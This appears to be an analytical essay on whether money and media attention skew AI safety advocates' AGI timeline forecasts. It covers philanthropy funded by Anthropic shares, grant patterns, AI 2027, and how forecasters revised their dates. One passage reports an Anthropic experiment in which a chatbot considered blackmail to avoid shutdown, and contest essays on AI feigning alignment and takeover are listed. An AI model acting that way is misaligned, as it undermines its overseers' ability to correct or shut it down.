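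When an AI company's share price rises, safety organisations' funding takes time to follow. Shareholders have to sell or donate their shares, and people inside a newly listed company usually have to wait some months before doing either. A foundation then has to choose grantees, and the grantees have to hire. Some shareholders will put off selling even when they are free to, and confidence in fast progress can delay their donations further. In February, Anthropic offered to let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, but Transformer reports that buyers struggled to find sellers because many employees thought the company was worth more.

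By Transformer's estimate, dozens or perhaps hundreds of Anthropic employees have pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities, but no law obliges them or the founders to keep their pledges. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of charitable assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects $40 billion a year from this wealth, which assumes that donors spend about a tenth of the assets annually.

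Grants have begun to rise, though most of this money has not yet arrived. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly to build up organisations, which need time to hire and plan before they can use the new donations well. According to The Next Web, the next wave of money for independent investigators depends on the share sales of the companies they investigate. If AI progress stalled and the shares collapsed, organisations that had expanded in expectation of the money would have to cut staff.

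This arrangement gives nobody much reason to lie about when AGI will arrive, because an individual grantee can do little to move Anthropic's share price by publishing an early date. But it does give thousands of people a reason to hope that AI companies succeed, and that hope can skew even sincere forecasts. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who did early work on digital currency, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he expected the shares to bias what he thought and said about the company.

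The same interest could make safety organisations less alarmist than critics expect. A strict pause on AI development would probably lower the value of the shares that fund safety work. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal alone doesn't prove that motive, but if she were right, Coefficient Giving would be funding groups that forecast fast progress only if their demands were moderate.

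### How donors and grantees handle the conflict

Berger told Smith, "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said that Coefficient Giving has less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. But Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job there had influenced any grant.

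Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to list the relationships and financial interests that might affect their work, and to update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers may recommend that the person disclose the conflict to the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the decision. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. These rules are sensible, but they apply to team members, and the largest financial interest belongs to the donors, whose money the organisation can't easily give up. In 2025 it more than doubled the funding it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If many of the new donors turn out to be Anthropic employees, more people will control the money, but it will depend just as much on AI shares.

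Grantees have different rules on taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has declined donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. OpenAI paid for Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this only after the benchmark was in use. The Center for AI Safety and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees when Transformer asked in March 2026.

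SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices, shows how hard it is to judge a conflict of interest from the outside. Campos, the co-author of the study of safety philanthropy, founded it. Its main funder is Tallinn, an Anthropic researcher advises it on projects that include its rating method, and Anthropic consistently comes first in its ratings. Yet *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. Anthropic might come first because it takes more care than its rivals or because the raters share its idea of what care involves, and the scores are consistent with both. No regulator requires such an organisation to disclose its funders.

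Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares but hopes for grants from people who do would satisfy a narrow reading of the rule and still have a financial interest in the company.

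### Whether grants follow the forecasts

Coefficient Giving openly says that when it expects transformative AI to arrive affects how much it spends. The first reason it gives for expanding its AI work is that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner, perhaps within a few years. The head of its AI safety grants says their own timelines have also shortened and that people who took short timelines seriously are "looking increasingly correct". In 2025 the organisation also set up a team to plan for transformative AI within a few years. This is good evidence for part of the accusation, because the whole field received more money when the funder's timeline shortened.

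The evidence that a grantee has to share the funder's timeline is weaker. Coefficient Giving says that most of its AI work is worth doing even if timelines are long, and its other AI teams spread their grants across different possible timelines. It also kept giving when many people thought that progress had stalled. In November 2025, weeks after Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents slop, it awarded Redwood Research $36 million. One grant proves little, but this one suggests that the funder's giving doesn't depend only on excitement about AI.

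A grantee's yearly income is a poor test of whether its funding depends on fast AI progress. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it still spent $2.9 million. The drop more likely came from a large grant ending, or from Redwood having recorded several years of funding at once, than from a change in how soon people expected advanced AI, which changed far less.

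Donors' fortunes can also move in the opposite direction from forecasts. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. OpenAI released ChatGPT that month, and many forecasters shortened their timelines over the following year. If grants depended mainly on short timelines, other donors should have replaced the lost money quickly, but *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says the field instead became more dependent on a single funder. Tallinn has said that crypto prices and the difficulty of selling shares limit how much he gives, and neither has much to do with what his grantees predict.

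### Paying people who disagree

Around the end of 2024, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote that the organization had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with the basic premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubted that AI poses such a risk at all. The claim is hard to assess without knowing how many people Coefficient Giving funded in total, how much the dissenters received, and whether they disagreed about AI timelines. The same grantmaker acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. So at least one kind of viewpoint affects who gets Moskovitz's money, although Coefficient Giving says it helps such groups find other donors.

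Its AI Worldviews Contest of 2023 was a more direct attempt to pay for disagreement. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, offered $225,000 for essays that might change its thinking on how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely a catastrophic loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. All six winning essays gave reasons to worry less or to expect AGI later.

| Prize | Winners | Argument |
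|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to leap suddenly beyond its safety training |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is very unlikely to pretend to share its developers' goals by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Historical comparisons suggest fairly low starting probabilities for an AI takeover |
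| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that only imitates people probably won't threaten human survival |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Allowing for uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe makes low-risk worlds more likely |

Only the essay by Halperin and his co-authors was mainly about dates. It starts from a standard result in economics that links the real interest rate, r, to how fast people expect their consumption to grow:

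r ≈ ρ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, including the yearly chance that they won't live to enjoy their savings, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the interest rate should be about 3%. If people expected AI to raise growth to 10%, they would see less need to save, and the rate should rise to about 11%. If they instead expected a 5% yearly chance of extinction, ρ would rise, taking the rate to about 8%. Expecting either a good or a bad outcome from AGI should therefore lead to high interest rates, but long-term real rates were low in early 2023. The essay concludes that either the markets were wrong or AGI was not close.

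Open Philanthropy said the judges sometimes rewarded clear arguments they disagreed with, which makes the contest better evidence of openness. Still, the prize money came to less than 0.2% of what the organisation committed to AI safety the following year. A contest can attract a good essay, but it doesn't pay anyone's salary for long enough to build the sceptical research programme that Nuño Sempere thought the field was missing. An essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1% won nothing, possibly more because of its method, which multiplied the probabilities of ten separate steps, than because of its conclusion.

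Epoch AI is a better test, because Coefficient Giving has funded it for years. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch, announced a company called Mechanize. It builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise, and its stated aim is to automate all work. That month Besiroglu and Erdil also argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AI able to replace most workers was probably decades away. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave 2045 as his median estimate for nearly full automation of society and said that on balance he supported faster AI development.

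Many safety advocates were furious. They felt that charitable money meant to reduce the danger had trained people who were now trying to speed up AI, and some said they had wrongly assumed that Epoch's purpose was to reduce extinction risk. The episode is awkward for both sides of the debate over whether grants depend on short timelines. Safety donors had supported a research group whose leading staff held long timelines, which they could hardly have done if they funded only people who expected advanced AI soon. But those staff left to start a business with private investors, so a count of people now in safety organisations would miss them. Such departures can create a selection effect even when funders tolerate long timelines.

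Epoch kept its main funder after the dispute. Coefficient Giving has since recommended a renewal of $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, up from less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four. A critic could reply that by 2026 Epoch was publishing evidence that AI progress had accelerated, which suited a funder whose timelines had shortened. Coefficient Giving's AI budget was also growing at least as fast as its grants to Epoch, so the renewal isn't a sign of special favour, but it does count against the idea that a public forecast of 2045 ruins an organisation's chances of funding.

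### What would settle it

Nobody appears to have published data on grants sorted by applicants' timelines. People with short timelines are more likely to apply, so a researcher would need both the successful and the rejected applications, and a record of what each applicant predicted before applying.

Even then the sample would have to be fairly large. If a funder accepted 20% of applicants with short timelines and 10% of equally qualified applicants with long ones, a researcher would need about 200 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Judging who is equally qualified is also harder in this field than in most. A malaria charity can count the children who survive, but Campos and Schiff point out that some of the dangers safety groups work on may appear only in the future, which leaves their funders with little feedback on what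 works. Grantmakers have to rely on judgement, and they may see better judgement in applicants who share their view of the future.

A cheaper test would compare the grant renewals of organisations that moved their forecast dates later with those of similar organisations that did not. A funder could also remove the timelines from copies of some proposals, send the original and edited versions to different reviewers, and compare the scores. Coefficient Giving has the applications and the money to run this experiment, while outsiders mostly see only the grants it makes.

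## What kinds of claims win attention

Safety advocates and their critics compete for attention as well as money, and a striking forecast can win an audience even if it brings in no grants. If the public rewards forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon, forecasters have a reason to publish them whatever their donors think. Claims that scaling has hit a wall also attract attention, and leading publications ran them in November 2024 and again after GPT-5 came out. Editors can make headlines out of either claim because both announce a change. A forecast that AI will improve about as quickly next year as it did last year is harder to make into a headline, even when it is correct.

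### The title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has the best-known early date in its title. Co-author Eli Lifland explains where the year came from in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median forecast for AGI was then 2027. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland says that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been "a pretty large amount of work", and that everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

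This explanation of the story's date is believable, and the title follows from the story. Kokotajlo had also put a year in a title in 2021, when he published a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like", long before he had the AI Futures Project to promote.

But the authors did want a large audience. Lifland says they hoped a story would feel more real than an abstract argument. He also says Scott Alexander's rewriting made the drafts much more engaging and was probably a very large part of the story's success. A story set in 2027 is also more gripping than one set in 2027 or possibly the 2030s. Keeping the year was both convenient and good for publicity, so we can't infer from that choice which mattered more to them.

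*AI 2027* got more attention than Lifland had expected, at about the 90th percentile of his guesses. He thinks the name helped focus readers on the date, more than the team had anticipated. He is fairly pleased that many people concluded AGI could arrive quickly, which was roughly the message, but some readers treated 2027 as an exact prediction or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and their medians were "somewhat longer".

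### How newspapers found a retreat

A forecaster's mode and median can be years apart. Suppose someone gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving in 2025, 10% in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and leaves the other 37% for later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is the middle of 2029, when the chances add up to 50%. A reader who hears the mode one year and the median the next will think the forecaster has pushed the date back two years, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

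Newspapers misreported a change in AI forecasts in January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland complains that The Guardian, The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post compared the mode of the old forecast with the new model's output at median settings. They also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the website said the settings it displayed were Lifland's.

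The size of the retreat depends heavily on which dates a reader compares:

| Comparison | Earlier date | Date in January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median with his own later median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| The title with Kokotajlo's median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |
| Lifland's median with his own later median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
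| The title with Lifland's median | 2027 | January 2035 | About 7.5 years |

(These are dates for AGI, and a year given without a month counts as the middle of that year.)

The newspapers were right that both men had moved their forecasts later. Lifland accepts part of the blame, writing that "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". The group has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

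Coverage like this discourages forecasters from revising in public, because a modest change can look like an embarrassing retreat. Yet a forecaster has to revise eventually, even after learning nothing else except that AGI hasn't arrived. In the example above, if 2025 and 2026 pass without AGI, ruling out those two years moves the median about eight months later. Forecasters who fear the headlines might keep an old date or give only vague ranges. The AI Futures Project has instead begun publishing updates every few months, which makes each revision more routine, though journalists still choose which ones to report.

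A forecaster who only wanted attention would have less to fear, since the retreat itself made international news. It did so mainly because the original date was so dramatic. Few newspapers would report that an expert had moved a forecast from 2060 to 2063.

Revising a forecast towards an earlier date creates a different temptation, to put the striking date in the title and leave the uncertainty for the text. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, with the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The post is more careful than its title. They think AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also warn that they wrote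 quickly and may have made modelling errors. They chose the title even though they knew by then how readers treat a year in a title. "After all" also revives the impression they had tried to correct in January, that 2027 had been their firm prediction.

Some safety advocates dislike this habit. Valentine (2025), in the LessWrong forum post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but loops. Valentine guessed that by 2028 people would admit their timelines had been a little short and then insist that AGI was close. If 2028 felt much like June 2025, Valentine proposed, the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom. The post drew 146 comments, so doubts about early dates can attract attention even among people who tend to expect AGI soon.

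### Jacob Coxon's thread

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his thread on X drew more than 100 million views within days and 173 million by 25 September, according to Johnston. Earlier researchers had given similar warnings to far smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about 1 million in two days.

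Coxon wrote in his thread that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, while Lichtenberg quotes no date from the other two. The date can't explain much of the attention his thread got, because so much else had changed. Several of Coxon's colleagues backed him publicly, and one, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". Americans had also turned against data centres in the spring. Polls found that most people opposed having one nearby, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year.

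The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that earlier warnings did not catch on, and that people became more receptive as AI grew more powerful. He attributes the rest to human nature, because "fear sells". Lambert has no reason to flatter Coxon, since he considers the chance of complete human extinction too low to be worth discussing, but he believes that Coxon acted sincerely.

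A story's popularity can help it spread further. Lichtenberg applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible to people because they keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is very weak evidence of whether he was right.

Coxon arranged an exclusive with The Wall Street Journal before posting his thread, and Lambert suspects he also asked safety groups to share the thread. Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan happened to come out the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic media coordination rather than a mass political campaign, and thinks nobody involved knew how widely the thread would spread.

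Others are more suspicious. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the veteran AGI researcher Goertzel (2026) says that Coxon was a committed believer in AI doom before he joined an AI company, and that his resignation was part of an organised group's media strategy. Goertzel still calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt". Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the public relations firm DEY. booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any third party.

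If those sources are right, Coxon misled people about his publicity, which is a good reason to check his other statements but poor evidence that he invented his fears. Someone who believed that AI might kill everyone within four years would want the largest possible audience and might well accept professional help to get it.

### What the public took from it

Polls after the resignation found widespread concern. About a week after the thread, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported a survey in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. In October, 64% of Americans said the same in an AP-NORC poll, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters wanted new regulations.

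Different pollsters ran the first two polls and asked different groups of people, so the 14-point difference between them does not show a rise of that size in a month. Polling by Blue Rose Research is better evidence of a change. Johnston reports that it suggests the importance of AI to the public rose more in one week than it had over the previous year. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also describes growing concern.

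People who say that AI is developing too fast presumably think it is still advancing, but they don't need a view on when AGI will arrive. They may be thinking of data centres, children's use of chatbots or their own jobs.

The public's attention also seems to be a poor guide to what moves people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomised study in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, with 14 points out of 100. The essay also contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest, so the experiment is the stronger evidence.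 It suggests that advocates who want new laws quickly would often do better to talk about something other than extinction.

### The backlash and Johnston's study

The thread also set off a campaign against safety advocates. President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Some critics focused on METR, whose measurements had become important to the debate. Foundation for Freedom Online, for example, attacked the METR chief executive's support for open borders and METR's work with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets over half its money from the federal government. Neither would show that METR's measurements were wrong.

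Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was behind the backlash. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected over 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine types. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. He then plotted how often the accounts used each type each day.

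Johnston found that every line of attack predated Coxon's thread but became much more common immediately after it. He attributes much of the activity to an overlapping network that includes the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and industry-backed campaign groups such as Leading the Future. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, and a few critics on the left who dismiss talk of AI danger as industry hype.

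The study usefully describes the most active accounts, but it can't show that anyone coordinated them. Johnston picked the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so they don't represent everyone who was sceptical of Coxon. Criticism would probably also have risen suddenly if thousands of people had independently disliked a thread that over 100 million had seen. Parker Thayer had used similar evidence against the other side when he pointed out that safety advocates' accounts shared the thread in its first minutes, so anyone convinced by one of these arguments should probably be convinced by both.

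Johnston is also an advocate. He works for the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies, and he wrote the article to rebut the backlash. He acknowledges that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too, and that the accusation of running a messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". A stronger study would apply the same searches and categories to safety advocates' accounts, and have people who didn't know the hypothesis sort the posts.

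The attacks he highlights are about advocates' politics and motives, or the best form of law, and none of them depends on the claim that AI has stopped improving. In September 2026, accusing safety advocates of running a "psy op" was evidently a better way to win attention than making that claim.

### Paying for an audience

Campaigners can pay to reach audiences they don't attract themselves. ControlAI, a British group that warns about superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and a SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. ControlAI's frightening message got about 200 times as many views when someone with an established audience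 delivered it, though fear may also help attract attention.

Other safety groups also support creators. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required participants to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. A video about workplace automation would satisfy that rule, whatever its conclusion. Hank Green, the best-known host of SciShow, says he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", so taking ControlAI's money evidently didn't commit him to its forecast.

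YouTube creator Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down, and few people watched it. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This is close to an experiment because the video itself stayed the same, although YouTube might have begun recommending it for other reasons. It is evidence that more severe claims attract viewers, but it doesn't show whether claims about dates do.

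The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who makes popular science videos, gave a more troubling account in September 2026. The headline of Worrall (2026), on the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That?, quotes her as saying, "I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us". Such an offer would support the accusation that AI safety funders pay for conclusions as well as coverage. But one offer can't show how common the practice is, and sponsoring a video on AI risk is very different from dictating its conclusion. Determining which was offered would require comparing the sponsor's contract with Green's. Hossenfelder's line also makes an excellent headline, so accusations of alarmism can benefit from the same appetite for drama.

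AI safety funding reaches news outlets through the Tarbell Center. According to Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, the center pays journalists an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports and up to $20,000 for some. Its fellows have worked for up to two years at outlets including Bloomberg, NBC News and The Guardian. Tarbell says that donors have no involvement, an independent panel scores applications, its staff never see a story before publication, and each article discloses the grant. Dossier replies that Tarbell's staff make the final choice when the panelists disagree.

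Dossier is right that this gives Tarbell some power over coverage, but it describes Tarbell as favouring stories about dangerous capabilities, safety pledges and corporate misconduct, all of which can be covered without predicting when AGI will arrive. The Guardian has hosted Tarbell fellows, and it also ran the headline about Kokotajlo delaying his timeline. That is only one article, but it was awkward for safety advocates.

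The industry's allies also pay for attention. Obsolete quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz's finding that marketing agencies working for the industry-backed group Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread warnings about Chinese technology. A staff member at one agency said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, noticed similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. He suspected that someone had paid them, but similar wording can also come from shared talking points. A political attack can also help its target. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that when Leading the Future singled out Alex Bores, who was then far from the front of his primary race, the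 attention boosted his campaign.

Both the industry's allies and safety groups are mostly paying for messages that assume AI matters a great deal. None of these campaigns promotes the idea that AI progress has stalled.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have compared how much attention short timelines, long timelines and claims of a scaling wall get when the arguments are equally good and the people making them equally well known. *AI discourse analyzed* has the closest data. The project collected 400,000 posts by about 740 prominent accounts on X, ranked the accounts by authority, and used AI to estimate each person's timeline and probability of doom. A researcher could use these data to check whether people with short timelines get more views per post, but famous people get more views whatever they predict, and the AI's estimates of their timelines may be wrong.

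Comparing individual posts would take a large sample because luck matters so much. The resignation posts by Coxon, Leike and Sharma made broadly similar claims and reached about 100 million, 6 million and 1 million people. Measured in powers of ten, their reach has a standard deviation, σ, of about 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ at the usual significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many posts of each kind:

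n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

If claims with early dates typically reach twice as many people, δ is about 0.3 and n is about 175. Three famous posts give only a crude estimate of σ, but a handful of viral examples is clearly too few to show whether claims with early dates reach more people.

A news site could run a one-day experiment that would settle much of the question of which claims about AI win attention. It would publish one article on AI progress and show each visitor one of several headlines at random, such as "AGI could arrive by 2028", "AGI is probably decades away" and "AI progress has hit a wall". The article would have to discuss all three possibilities so that every headline was fair. If 2% of readers normally clicked and a more dramatic headline raised that to 3%, about 3,800 readers per headline would usually be enough to detect the difference.

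## How safety-focused forecasters responded to signs of a slowdown

If safety advocates gain from predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon, they should be reluctant to push their predictions back when AI progress disappoints. The pessimism about AI progress in 2025 tested this. Three safety-focused forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, published dated forecasts throughout the period. In 2025 all three moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again.

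### Kokotajlo and Lifland

The AI Futures Project has published a dated history of both men's forecasts up to January 2026, and its later updates extend it.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 | |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2032 | A new forecasting method and the pre-training slowdown |
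| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Early dates from the model behind *AI 2027* |
| July 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2033 | Corrections to that model, and evidence that AI slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | A conversation with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027*, and early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
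| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | 2027 | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

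An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would give up its human programmers to keep, so it should arrive before AGI. The rows for different milestones therefore can't be compared directly. In August 2026 the group clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some of the small change that month may come from this clarification.

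Kokotajlo's February 2025 revision of his forecast is the most direct response to claims that AI progress was slowing. He credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who had estimated how long AI would take to get from high benchmark scores to real research work. He added that he probably found it convincing because events like the pre-training slowdown had shaped his intuitions. He was two months from publishing *AI 2027*, when an early date would have been most useful to him.

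Lifland shortened his timeline by one year that April, then lengthened it by four years by November. His July revision followed METR's finding that experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they used AI tools. The finding was unwelcome to anyone predicting that AI would soon automate programming, and he accepted it within weeks.

Both men made most of the cuts to their timelines well before *AI 2027* came out. Kokotajlo's forecasts imply a median of about 2070 as of 2018 and 2050 as of early 2020, and by November 2020 he gave even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030. His forecast reached 2027 in December 2022, soon after he joined OpenAI and before he had the AI Futures Project to promote.

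Lifland's history is more awkward for safety advocates. In 2021 his median was 2060, and he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those with short timelines. By mid-2024 his median was 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why he made the last part of that change, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. The selection effect he had once corrected for may therefore have influenced his own forecast. He might also have learned good arguments from those people, and GPT-4 had improved on earlier models faster than he expected.

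### How they arrived at the dates for 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had each brought their forecast for the Automated Coder forward by about a year and a half. They explained in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they had added three new models to their data, including Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time. Both had previously used 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now used four and Lifland 4.5.

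After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of his revision came from a judgement about how capable the AI had to be, and the rest from evidence about its pace. Readers can check the time horizons but not whether Opus 4.6 justified the lower requirement.

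The August update relied less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their favourite replacement is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

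months to go = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the number of months u − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo chose u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, for which the formula gives about 21 months, or May 2028. The full model also counts AI's effect on the speed of research, and his final median was November 2027.

The simple version changes a lot with its inputs:

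| Uplift today | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 5 months | September 2027 |

METR thought its range of 1.04 to 1.2 was too low, because people who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that sometimes made them work without it. Kokotajlo thought Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their uplift. His figure of 2 is a reasonable compromise, but a forecaster could defend 4 if they wanted an early date or 1.2 if they wanted a late one.

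The three authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing parameters, although Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before he set his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates. He says he guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give. But he chose all three sets of inputs and already had a strong sense of when AI would automate coding, so the similar dates are weaker evidence than if three unconnected people had each chosen one set.

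### Greenblatt's two changes of mind

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. On 20 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 came out, he lowered these estimates to 15% and 45%.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) found no slowdown in AI by its own measurements. It calculated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. But it had earlier seemed quite plausible to the writer that companies would get much more from reinforcement learning, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August, and GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The post also noted that pre-training seemed to be giving weaker returns than before, and that OpenAI had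 apparently not thought a much larger pre-trained model worth building for GPT-5.

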